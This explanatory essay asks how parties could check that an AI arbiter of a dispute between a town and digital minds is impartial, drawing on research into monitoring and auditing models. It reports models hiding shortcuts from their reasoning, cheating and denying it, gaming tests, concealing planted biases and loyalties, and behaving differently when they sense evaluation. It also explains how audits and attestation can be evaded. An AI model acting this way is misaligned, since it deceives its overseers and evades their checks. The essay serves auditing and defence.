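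Models will probably become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. OpenAI expects this for two reasons. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that stronger base models reason better without written steps, and that later training can give models more control over what they write. Such control can also go unnoticed. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of it than any other current model, but nobody knew this when Google released the model because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet.

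Developers can also make reasoning less informative by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. The penalized run was small and did not feed into any released model.

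A developer who penalised an arbiter for partisan-sounding reasoning might make it mention "digital" less often without reducing the number of biased rulings. Well-meaning parties could make this mistake together if they rejected every draft arbiter whose reasoning offended one of them.

Written reasoning is still worth reading because it can reveal bias. If an arbiter writes that software can wait because it doesn't really suffer, and the parties never agreed on that, the digital minds have good grounds to object. The parties learn much less about whether the arbiter is impartial from reasoning with no such passage. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) took a similar view in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that reading a model's reasoning is useful for safety but misses some misbehaviour, and that developers could easily lose the ability to do it.

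### Finding a party's identity inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, called an *activation*. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in that space. For example, the activations for texts about women may lie further along some direction than those for texts about men.

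Karvonen and Marks used such directions to reduce bias in hiring. When they gave models short, simple prompts with an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated candidates of different races and genders almost equally. They then kept the instruction but added realistic details, such as the company's name and culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap grew from 2% to 11%. A town that tested an arbiter on bare, one-paragraph disputes could miss this kind of bias.

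To remove the gaps, they did the following at each layer:

1. Run the model on many short texts about Black and white people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number by how much it normally varies. Scaled to a length of 1, the result is the direction *u*.
3. Find where each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
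4. While the model reads a real résumé, move every activation *v* to the midpoint:

*v′* = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

Here *v*·*u* measures how far *v* lies along *u*. It is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8), *b* = 6 and *v* = (5, 10). Then *v*·*u* = 3 + 8 = 11, which is 5 past the midpoint *b*. Subtracting 5*u* = (3, 4) from *v* leaves (2, 6), which lies at 6 along *u*. This edit moves every résumé to the midpoint along the racial direction and changes nothing in the directions at right angles to it.

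The gaps usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%. The directions came from artificial texts but worked on real résumés, even when the only clue to a candidate's race was membership of a college's alumni group. Hiding candidates' names would not have removed that clue. The change lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Because the method requires white-box access, Karvonen and Marks tested it only on four models with public weights.

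A party with the arbiter's weights could look for a "human or digital" direction in the same way, using matched case files with human and digital claimants. It would probably find one, but that wouldn't prove bias, because an arbiter has to keep track of which claimant is digital to write a coherent ruling. The party could then neutralise the direction and rerun a set of paired cases. If the rulings favoured digital claimants before the change and treat both sides equally after it, the arbiter was probably using the claimants' identity. If the rulings don't change, either the bias comes from something else or there was none.

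The direction could also represent facts that should affect the ruling. Software in training text often has backups, copies and low power needs, so an activation that represents "digital" may partly represent "has a backup". If the parties have agreed that backups matter, neutralising the direction could change an impartial arbiter's rulings. Testers can reduce this problem by deriving the direction from files in which human and digital claimants have the same backups, speed and power needs.

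The dam dispute is harder than hiring for two reasons. First, a case file describes both parties, while a résumé describes only one candidate, and an arbiter that represents the parties too similarly might confuse their claims. Second, an uploaded human might fall anywhere between "human" and "digital". Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two genders, and they suggest that other cases may need several directions at once.

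### Searching for a planted bias

Looking for a direction requires some idea of what the bias is about. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied how well auditors do without any such idea. They planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of the same model, using four methods for each behaviour, and trained all 56 resulting models not to admit the behaviour. Models with one of these behaviours gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally, which is close to what a litigant fears from an arbiter.

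An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made 10 guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
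| Writing the user's side of a chat, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing from a given opening, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries of ready-made test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped only on some models. They helped most on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had milder training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had the same milder training but had learned from example conversations. They lowered the success rate by nearly 4 points on models with stronger training against confession.

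Success rates were much lower on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. Investigators succeeded 22.2% of the time on average across all the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Even the best figures overstate the investigators' accuracy, because an investigator could make one correct guess and nine wrong ones and still be counted as successful. The town and the digital minds would need to know which guess was correct.

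The ranking seems encouraging for a party without the arbiter's weights, but the best tools require more than chat access. An auditor must be able to submit raw text or write the first words of the model's answer, and a developer may not allow this. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for models that hid a fact, such as the user's gender. Supplying the opening words of an answer was the most effective method, while white-box tools helped less.

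### Why good tools don't always help

A tool can produce useful evidence without helping the auditor who has it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. The gap arose partly because the investigator never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When a helper model wrote varied prompts and ran them all, the same basic tool became the best in the study.

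Tools also distracted investigators. Those who read summaries of ready-made conversations asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. Models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent investigators after false leads.

An investigator with the right evidence might still not understand what it means. One model cheated at programming by writing code that worked only on the test cases. An interpretability tool found internal features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. On a model with a hidden hostility to AI regulation, the same tool raised the number of successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. The features it found were related to regulation and criticism of government, so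 the investigator knew what to ask about.

If a court gave the town the arbiter's weights, its two engineers would face the same gap. They could practise on models with known biases before examining the arbiter. They could also use a stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, since a stronger model may use its tools better. However, real biases may be harder to find than planted ones, because brief fine-tuning tends to leave clear traces inside a model, while a bias learned from human writing in general could be more diffuse.

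Questioning a model is a weak safeguard against deliberate tampering. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box audits rarely detected a narrow planted loyalty. Auditors did better when they knew whom the loyalty served, but detection was still low. The town and the digital minds have that advantage, since each knows that the other is the most likely beneficiary.

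### Asking the arbiter

A party could also ask the arbiter whether it is biased, but models' reports about themselves are unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five leading models AISI tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

A *lie detector* for language models estimates whether a model believes what it is saying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four in *Did you lie?*. In one, another AI model reads the full response, including the reasoning. Another checks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions asked afterwards. The other two examine the model's activations, so they require white-box access.

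The researchers first told 31 models to lie about facts they knew. All four detectors worked fairly well, and better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something. One of these hid its belief that the user was a woman. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form *allée*, but when the user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it replied that it had no information.

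Most of the detectors did badly on these trained models. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that don't read the reasoning had median scores of 0.50 to 0.65, down from 0.81 to 0.85. The AI judge that reads the reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had built these models from examples whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which made the judge's task easier.

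Suppose 100 of 1,000 arbiters are lying about their bias, and a detector correctly classifies 65% of the liars and 65% of the honest arbiters. It will flag 65 liars and 315 honest arbiters, so only 17% of those it flags will be lying. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors may still be useful alongside other tools but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss a bias that the arbiter doesn't know it has. An arbiter that learned to undervalue digital claims from its training text may not believe that it does so, and would then deny it honestly. The French translation suggests that a party with black-box access would do better to give the arbiter a task whose answer depends on what it knows about the claimants than to ask it what it knows.

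### Arbiters that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Testers can search its reasoning for remarks that a scenario looks artificial, but counting these remarks gives only a minimum for how often it recognises tests, because it can do so without writing this down. Testers can also show it a mixture of real and invented cases and ask which are which. To find out whether recognition changes its behaviour, they also have to compare how it behaves when it thinks it is being observed and when it doesn't.

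More models are recognising when they are being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as US models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. In December, AIAIAI.FYI summarised an OpenAI statement that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (*OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). According to 凤凰网, AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored.

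An arbiter may treat both copies in a paired-case test fairly because both look invented. Suppose it favours digital claimants by 5 percentage points in real hearings, but recognises 60% of test files and rules impartially on those. The tests would then show a gap of only 2 points, and the parties would need about 2,500 pairs to detect the bias as reliably as they could with 400 if the arbiter recognised none. If it recognised every test file, no number of pairs would be enough.

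This makes clean results from hypothetical cases weaker evidence of impartiality, especially with a recent model. A test that finds bias still counts, since an arbiter that wanted to look impartial would have no reason to show a bias it didn't have. The arbiter's ability to recognise tests could also help the parties at first. No digital mind has ever been a litigant, so the arbiter might mistake the real dam hearing for a test and take more care to be impartial. That protection would disappear once such hearings became routine.

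The parties could make their test files more realistic by adapting filings from real disputes over water or electricity and checking that the details don't contradict one another. After the arbiter starts work, they could also mix invented cases with real ones, as long as nobody acts on the rulings in the invented cases. A party with white-box access might look for a direction in the model's activations that represents "this is a test", then neutralise it during the tests. The other party would have to trust that the first party had done this correctly.

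### Relying on the other side's audit

Suppose the data centre's operator hosts the arbiter, and the digital minds use their white-box access to audit it. The town has only black-box access and receives a report.

A town that uses an AI arbiter can test for a bias that an audit report describes. If the auditors say that the arbiter gives more power to claimants who write formally, the town can submit the same requests in formal and informal versions and compare the rulings. It doesn't need to understand activations or trust the people who studied them. The town can't check a finding of no bias in the same way, because its own tests may miss whatever the auditors missed or left out.

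The town could at least test the auditors' skill. It could hire a laboratory to prepare 20 models, toss a coin for each to decide whether to plant a bias in it, and have the auditors say which are biased. Someone guessing at random would get 18 or more right only about 0.02% of the time. A good score would show that the auditors can find biases like those the laboratory planted, but not that they reported everything they found in the real arbiter.

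An audit can also mislead the town without containing a false statement. Suppose the arbiter's preference for model-written prose and its bias against the label "digital" are each worth 2 megawatts and cancel out, as in the earlier example. The digital minds' auditors find the bias against the label, the town confirms it with paired cases, and both sides agree to neutralise it. The digital minds' share then rises from the correct 20 megawatts to 22, because nobody looked for the preference for model-written prose. The town would have done better to negotiate, before the audit began, which biases to look for.

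## Evidence about training history and the identity of the model

An audit of the finished arbiter can miss a planted bias, or find one without showing how it got there. The developer's training records could help with both problems, provided they are genuine and describe the same model that hears the case.

### What training records could show

Training records could help the parties choose a remedy for bias when test results alone are not enough. Suppose paired-case tests suggest that the arbiter gives the digital minds 1 megawatt too much. The developer's records might show that the data centre's operator paid the people who wrote the example disputes, in which case the right remedy could be new examples. If the records show that training rewarded rulings that treated a suspended mind as a dead one, the remedy could be new rewards. If they show that someone fine-tuned the model again a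 week before the hearing, it could be a return to the earlier version.

Training records are especially useful for finding biases that tests are unlikely to trigger. Suppose someone has trained the arbiter to favor one side whenever it sees a certain phrase. A town that could never guess the phrase might still notice that someone added 300 unexplained training examples after the developer had declared training finished. Records help less with a bias that nobody planned. If the arbiter undervalues digital minds' claims because most human writing does, no single entry in the records will look wrong.

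Outsiders have rarely had such records. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) noted that developers tend to describe their training data in general terms that nobody can verify, especially the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Those stages are also where someone could most easily teach an arbiter to favour one side.

### What inspecting the data can find

In the earlier example, the data centre won every training dispute that mentioned a reservoir. A program could expose this planted pattern by calculating, for each word, how often the digital side wins the disputes that contain it. If each side wins half of the disputes overall, the chance of the digital side winning all 300 reservoir cases by luck is 1 in 2<sup>300</sup>.

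The count could miss a rarer trigger. Suppose 50,000 different words each appear in 10 disputes. The digital side would win all 10 for about 49 of those words by chance, so a planted word would not stand out. The trigger could also be a pair of words, and 50,000 words make 1.25 billion pairs.

Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a screen for harmful content and still make a model misaligned. An inspection that finds nothing is therefore much weaker evidence than one that finds 300 suspicious reservoirs.

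### Proving a training history without publishing it

A developer that refuses to publish its data for commercial reasons can still publish a *cryptographic hash* of it, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the developer later shows the file to an auditor, the auditor can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. A match confirms that the file has not changed since the hash was published.

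This doesn't show that the developer trained the arbiter on that file. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the idea of a *proof of training data*, meaning any procedure by which a developer can convince someone else of which data produced a set of weights. They proposed two main checks:

- The developer commits in advance to the random numbers that training will use, so it cannot try many versions and keep a convenient one.
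- The verifier examines copies of the model from different points in training. A model does unusually well for a while on examples it has just seen, so the verifier can test whether an example really went in when the developer said it did.

These checks caught every attack known from earlier research on *proofs of learning*. In that method, which *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes, the developer hands over saved copies of the model and a list of the data used to train from each copy to the next. The verifier repeats the training from one copy and checks whether it arrives at the next. Checking every interval would mean repeating the whole training run, and the copies contain the weights, which the developer may want to keep secret.

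The model's starting point also matters, because a developer could train the arbiter first on rulings that favour the data centre and then on the agreed examples, but hand over a genuine record of only the second stage.

### Auditable fine-tuning

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, made such checks cheaper for fine-tuning. Their system relies on *secure hardware*, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. It works as follows:

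1. The developer publishes a hash of the starting model. The client supplies the data and chooses the training settings.
2. The developer fine-tunes the model on ordinary chips. The system divides the work into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. It saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends hashes of them to the client.
3. After training, the client picks some blocks to check.
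4. Secure hardware recalculates those blocks and reports whether the results match, without revealing the weights.

On a model with 14 billion parameters, the system increased training time by 11% to 28%. It also stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples, so fine-tuning an arbiter on 100,000 disputes would require storing about 9 to 15 terabytes. Checking a block took 30 seconds to 2 minutes.

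If the developer tampers with *k* blocks and the client checks a random fraction *π* of all blocks, the chance of catching it is about

1 − (1 − *π*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

In an example with an 8-billion-parameter model, checking 5% of blocks would have an 87% chance of catching a developer who skipped a quarter of the training steps. If the tampering affected only one block, the chance would be 5%. Checks are more likely to catch tampering when the client knows which blocks it would affect. If a developer replaced 10% of the training examples, checking 20% of all blocks would catch this 36% of the time, while checking only 10% of the blocks where data enter the model would catch it 98% of the time. The client should choose the blocks after training ends, so that the developer can't learn from early checks which blocks are safe to alter.

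This system would not have exposed the reservoir examples, because both sides had agreed to use the data that contained them. Jin and colleagues also assume that the client trusts the starting model, so the method doesn't cover a bias the model acquired earlier.

### Attestation

Even a perfect training history is useless if a different model hears the case. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that people not uncommonly suspect an organisation of running a different program from the one it claims to run. *Attestation* lets an outsider check this:

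1. During the audit, the auditors record the hashes of the arbiter's weights, its software and its courtroom instructions.
2. On the day of the hearing, secure hardware loads all three and calculates their hashes, which together are called the *measurement*.
3. The town sends the hardware a random number.
4. The hardware signs the measurement and the number with a secret key that belongs to that chip.
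5. The town uses the chip maker's published certificates to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. It then checks that the number is the one it sent, which rules out an old recording, and that the measurement matches the audited version.

The measurement must cover everything that could affect a ruling, including the arbiter's instructions and temperature setting. If it left out the instructions, the operator could add one to favour the data centre, and the measurement would still match.

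A matching measurement shows that the model is unchanged, but not whether it is fair. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, explains that a hash only identifies a program, so someone who has never seen the program learns that something with that hash is running, but not what it does. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which the cars' software behaved differently during official tests. Attestation would not have exposed this, because the same software ran in the tests and on the road. An arbiter that recognises test cases and rules fairly only on those would likewise pass both the tests and attestation.

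Attestation can also fail if someone gets physical access to the machine. Imamura cites an attack that extracts signing keys from current secure hardware with equipment costing less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can forge attestations. The data centre's operator would have both the access and a motive if it hosted the arbiter, so the town should insist on another host. Imamura recommends a neutral one, such as a cloud company, but the town might not see a company that also rents computers to digital minds as neutral.

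### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced a ruling without any special hardware. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe the general form. Write the arbiter's calculation as

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*,

where *x* is the case file, *w* is the secret weights and *y* is the ruling. The developer publishes a *commitment*, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then proves that it has weights that match the commitment and turn *x* into *y*.

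To do this, the developer's software converts the calculation into additions and multiplications and encodes the record of every step as a polynomial, an expression such as 3*t*² + 2*t* + 1. The verifier checks the polynomial at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. So if the degree is a million and there are 2 billion points to choose from, a false record would pass one check at most 0.05% of the time. Real systems use more checks or far more points. Most also use a hash to choose the points, which turns the interactive proof into a file that can convince anyone who checks it later, unlike Arthur's record of his exchange with Merlin.

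*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system took 388 seconds to prove the calculations of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method produces evidence in milliseconds but reveals some of the model's weights to the client. Solberg (*Sable*, November 2026) proved a 32-billion-parameter model's calculations for 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. This cost about 6.4 cents and took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At that rate, proving all 20,000 rulings in a test of 10,000 pairs would cost about $1,280 and take one processor three weeks.

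Solberg's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, however. Each one reveals something about the calculation, and secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, as many as that test would need. The method therefore suits an arbiter whose weights are already public. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights and works on a model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are active for each token. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token. It could confirm that the arbiter would name the digital minds as the winner after a given piece of reasoning, but not that the arbiter wrote that reasoning.

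Proofs also require exact arithmetic, whereas ordinary models round numbers in ways that can vary between machines. Solberg replaced the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the two versions gave the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The parties should run their bias tests on the version that will serve as arbiter, since the original might decide some cases differently.

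The main advantage of a proof over an attestation is that the parties don't have to trust the chip's maker, its built-in software or whoever has physical control of the machine. They rely instead on the cryptography and on the program that checks the proof. Someone who stole a chip's signing key could forge an attestation but not a proof.

### What a proof covers

A proof that the committed model produced a ruling leaves open whether the ruling was fair, but the parties can choose a more informative statement to prove. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe a procedure for proving a model's score on a test:

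1. The auditor says what the test will measure.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test cases.
4. The developer proves the model's score on them without revealing the weights.

The score can be the gap between a model's results on two sets of cases, such as the human and digital versions of the same disputes. The town could then learn its size without trusting the developer's arithmetic or seeing the weights. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the operations the prototype covers took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

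Liang and colleagues chose to prove a score because proving the training is much slower. They cite an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes per training step for an image-recognition model, so 1,000 steps would take more than ten days.

The developer must commit to a model before learning the test cases. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show that a developer who knows the cases first can obtain a valid certificate for a bad model. One certified model was right more than 99% of the time on the audit's cases and less than 30% of the time on fresh ones. Six of nine published certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography worked as intended, but it certified the model only on cases that the developer had already seen.

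Luck and colleagues' remedy is to use test cases that are independent of the model and its training data. The town and the digital minds should therefore keep their cases secret until the developer has committed to the arbiter, and write new ones for each audit. Published tests make it easy for outsiders to repeat an experiment, but they are a poor basis for a certificate.

### An allocator that applicants could check

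The closest existing design to an arbiter that both sides could check is for research grants. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, starts from a conflict between two aims. A funding agency wants to hide its model and scoring rules so that applicants can't write proposals to exploit them. Applicants want evidence that the agency really used the model and rules it had approved. Bicakci proposes the following process:

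1. Before the competition, the agency signs a list of the hashes of the approved model, scoring rules, instructions and software. It publishes the list in a permanent log, so it cannot change its policy afterwards without anyone noticing.
2. When a proposal arrives, the system records the file's hash. It then strips out hidden text and other invisible content, which might contain instructions to the model, and logs anything suspicious. It also records the hash of the cleaned version.
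3. Secure hardware loads the model and rules and signs a measurement of them.
4. The model scores the proposal. The hardware signs a record containing the scores, the time, the measurement and the hashes of both versions of the proposal.
5. Anyone who has this record can check the signature, compare the measurement with the published list, and confirm that nobody has altered the scores. By comparing hashes, they can also confirm that the agency evaluated the file that the applicant submitted.

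In the dam dispute, this would let the town detect whether the operator had swapped the arbiter for another model, replaced the town's filing with a weaker one, or changed the award afterwards. The digital minds would have the same protection, and neither side would need white-box access.

The cleaning step needs more care in a dispute between humans and digital minds. It keeps only readable text and the document's structure. If the digital minds put their evidence in embedded data that a human reader would not see, cleaning could remove much of their case and little of the town's, making the process biased even if the model is impartial. Cleaning takes place outside the secure hardware, but it follows fixed rules, so an auditor can repeat it and compare the hashes. Both sides should try the rules on their own files before agreeing to them.

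A bigger problem is that applicants in this design cannot study the model, but a party must study it to run paired-case tests. Unlimited test queries would let the digital minds learn which wording wins, while a ban on queries would leave both sides relying on someone else's audit. A ban would also matter less to digital minds that run on the arbiter's own model.

Bicakci's design is an untested proposal, and it leaves the final decision to a human panel, which the digital minds might not accept. It also depends on who keeps the list of approved versions. An agency that both runs the model and keeps the list has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci prefers that an independent body keep it.

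### Audits of hidden models

Attestation can also cover the audit itself. Bicakci credits Schnabl and colleagues with proposing *attestable audits* in 2025. In such an audit, secure hardware runs safety tests on a model and signs the results, so outsiders don't have to trust the auditors' computers or staff.

Imamura shows how to link an audit like this to the model in use. A public auditing program runs inside secure hardware, tests the model's hidden weights, and signs a statement giving the model's hash and score. At the hearing, the arbiter's attestation includes the hash of its weights. If the two hashes match, the town knows how the arbiter scored without seeing its weights. Imamura's prototype only ran a security scanner on short computer programs, and applying the method to a language model would require secure graphics processors.

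A developer could run many audits and show only the favourable ones. If a biased arbiter has a 10% chance of passing an audit with randomly chosen cases, its chance of passing at least one of 20 such audits is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. Imamura therefore advises people who rely on an audit to specify which one they require. The parties could also demand the result of every audit that used their cases.

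The town might want to know whether anyone with a stake in the data centre chose the arbiter's training examples, and the answer could be somewhere in thousands of private emails and files. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes putting an AI auditor inside secure hardware to read such material. An outsider asks the auditor questions, and it can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer reveals at most 2 bits of information, so if the outsider is limited to 40 questions, the answers reveal at most 80 bits, far too little to reconstruct the files.

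Rowstron tested the auditor on the code behind 21 computer science papers. Another AI turned each broad question, such as whether the code did what the paper described, into a series of simple ones. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes. When Rowstron supplied the wrong paper, the system correctly answered "no" for all 21 codebases. It was less reliable on questions of judgment. Three of the five broad questions were only about the code, such as whether it seemed complete, yet 18 of the 63 answers to these questions changed when Rowstron swapped the papers.

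The tests only simulated the secure hardware, and the auditor sent the material to an outside company's model. A developer could also hide instructions to the auditor in its files. The attempt would leave signed evidence, but perhaps not until after the dam ruling.

An AI auditor can also examine only the files it receives. The developer commits to hashes of those files before the questions start, so it can't alter the files during the audit, but it could leave out incriminating ones. Auditable fine-tuning would help. If the developer had already sent the parties hashes of the fine-tuning data, the auditor could confirm that it was reading the same data, although the emails could still be incomplete.

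### Trusting the hardware maker

Most of these methods require both sides to trust the companies that make secure hardware. Bicakci warns that a state with detailed knowledge of a chip's design could possibly forge attestations, and suggests using chips from several makers when the stakes are high. If the arbiter ran on chips from two makers, and the parties accepted a ruling only when both chips produced it, a forger would have to forge attestations from both.

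The digital minds might have special reason to doubt the chip makers. Humans own and run these companies, and human governments can give them orders. The digital minds may also depend on the same companies' chips to stay alive, which would make it risky to accuse a company of cheating. The town would have a similar worry if digital minds designed the chips.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the arbiter's hardware, but someone still has to check the proof on a computer. A resident of the town could use any laptop, since Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens takes 19 seconds to check on a single processor core. A digital mind does all its thinking, including checking proofs, on hardware that someone else may control. A host who can alter what the mind perceives could make a forged proof look valid. Copies of the mind on machines with different owners could each check the proof and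 compare results, so a deceiver would have to control all of those machines or the messages between them.

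## What parties to AI-assisted arbitration can check today

In *arbitration*, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it, and courts usually enforce the decision, called an *award*. The law already has ways to deal with an arbitrator whom one side distrusts. Since November 2025, an American institution has offered arbitration in which an AI drafts the award.

### How the law tests a human arbitrator

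Arbitrators must disclose interests and relationships that might cast doubt on their impartiality. A party can then object and ask for a replacement. After the award, the loser can ask a court to set it aside, but only on a few grounds, which in the US Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 include "evident partiality or corruption in the arbitrators".

Under the International Bar Association's guidelines on conflicts of interest, arbitrators should not serve if a reasonable third person who knew the facts would think it likely that "factors other than the merits of the case" might influence them. This is close to defining impartiality by which features of a case affect the ruling, but the guidelines apply the test through lists of outward circumstances. Someone who works for a party can't serve even if both sides consent. But arbitrators don't have to disclose a general opinion they have published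 on a legal question in the case, so one who had written that software has no legal rights might be able to hear the dam dispute.

Courts also consider whether an arbitrator appears biased. According to Mondaq's *Vento Motorcycles Inc v United Mexican States*, a Canadian appeal court held that a reasonable apprehension of bias in one arbitrator is enough to set an award aside. Arbitrators deliberate in secret, so a court can't know whether a biased one swayed the others.

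US courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, the law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government in *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, so bad reasoning is usually not enough to overturn an award. An arbitrator with no suspicious ties could therefore favor one side for years. Even a record of ruling for builders in 70 of 100 disputes would not prove bias, because the builders might have had better cases. A paired-case test could settle the question for an AI arbitrator, but not for a human, who would remember the first copy of the case.

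### The AAA's AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation, launched its AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025. At launch, the AAA offered it only for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page now offers it for two-party, documents-only commercial disputes.

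The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, part of the consulting firm McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to the law firm Akin, in *International Arbitration* (2026). Experts labelled further examples, and construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback during testing. Under the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a case goes roughly as follows:

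1. The claimant files the case and pays $2,500. Both parties have to agree to use the AI.
2. The parties take turns to submit arguments and evidence, with ten business days for each turn.
3. The AI summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties comment on the summaries.
4. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's national roster.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The human can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and signs the final version.

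The human arbitrator must disclose anything that might reasonably raise doubts about their impartiality, and the AAA will replace an arbitrator if a party accuses them of bias. The rules have no such procedure for the AI, although the parties agree to let it make a "preliminary decision".

Few parties seemed eager to try the AI Arbitrator. Another law firm, Quinn Emanuel, reports in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the system had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it.

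### What the parties can and cannot see

| Subject | What parties can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The case | The AI's summaries of claims, evidence and law | Its analysis of the key issues and its draft award |
| The human arbitrator | The arbitrator's name and disclosed interests | Why the AI picked this person, and how carefully they reviewed the draft |
| The model | Simulated decisions on cases a party submits | The training awards, the bias tests, and whether the simulator matches the real system |
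| The award | The final reasons and any citations | Which parts the AI wrote |

A suspicious party would struggle to find out more afterwards. Under the AAA's rules, the parties agree not to call the human arbitrator or any AAA employee as a witness. They can request copies of case documents, but the AAA decides which ones are confidential.

According to Akin, the AAA has told users that it detected and corrected biases, but Akin's account doesn't specify the biases or how large they were. In *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a presentation for the UN's trade law commission, the AAA said it had evaluated the system on completed cases before launch. The presentation gives no results, but it describes the standard as "human parity" rather than "theoretical perfection".

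Matching human arbitrators' awards is a poor test of impartiality. If past arbitrators had awarded builders 10% more than they deserved, an AI that did the same would match the old awards exactly, and one that awarded the correct amounts would look less accurate. The sentencing experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests this danger is real, since models whose sentences were closer to the courts' also tended to be more biased. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, adds that arbitration awards are often confidential, so the training set may be incomplete or selective. An outsider would have trouble checking whether it is.

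The closest thing to black-box access is the Resolution Simulator, which the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced in March. It gives one party a simulated decision, using the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. A family building firm in dispute with a national developer could use it for a paired-case test by swapping the descriptions "family firm" and "national developer". But the test would not reproduce a real hearing, because the simulator takes submissions from only one side and leaves out the human arbitrator, who might remove a bias or add one. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* warns against confusing the simulator with the AI Arbitrator.

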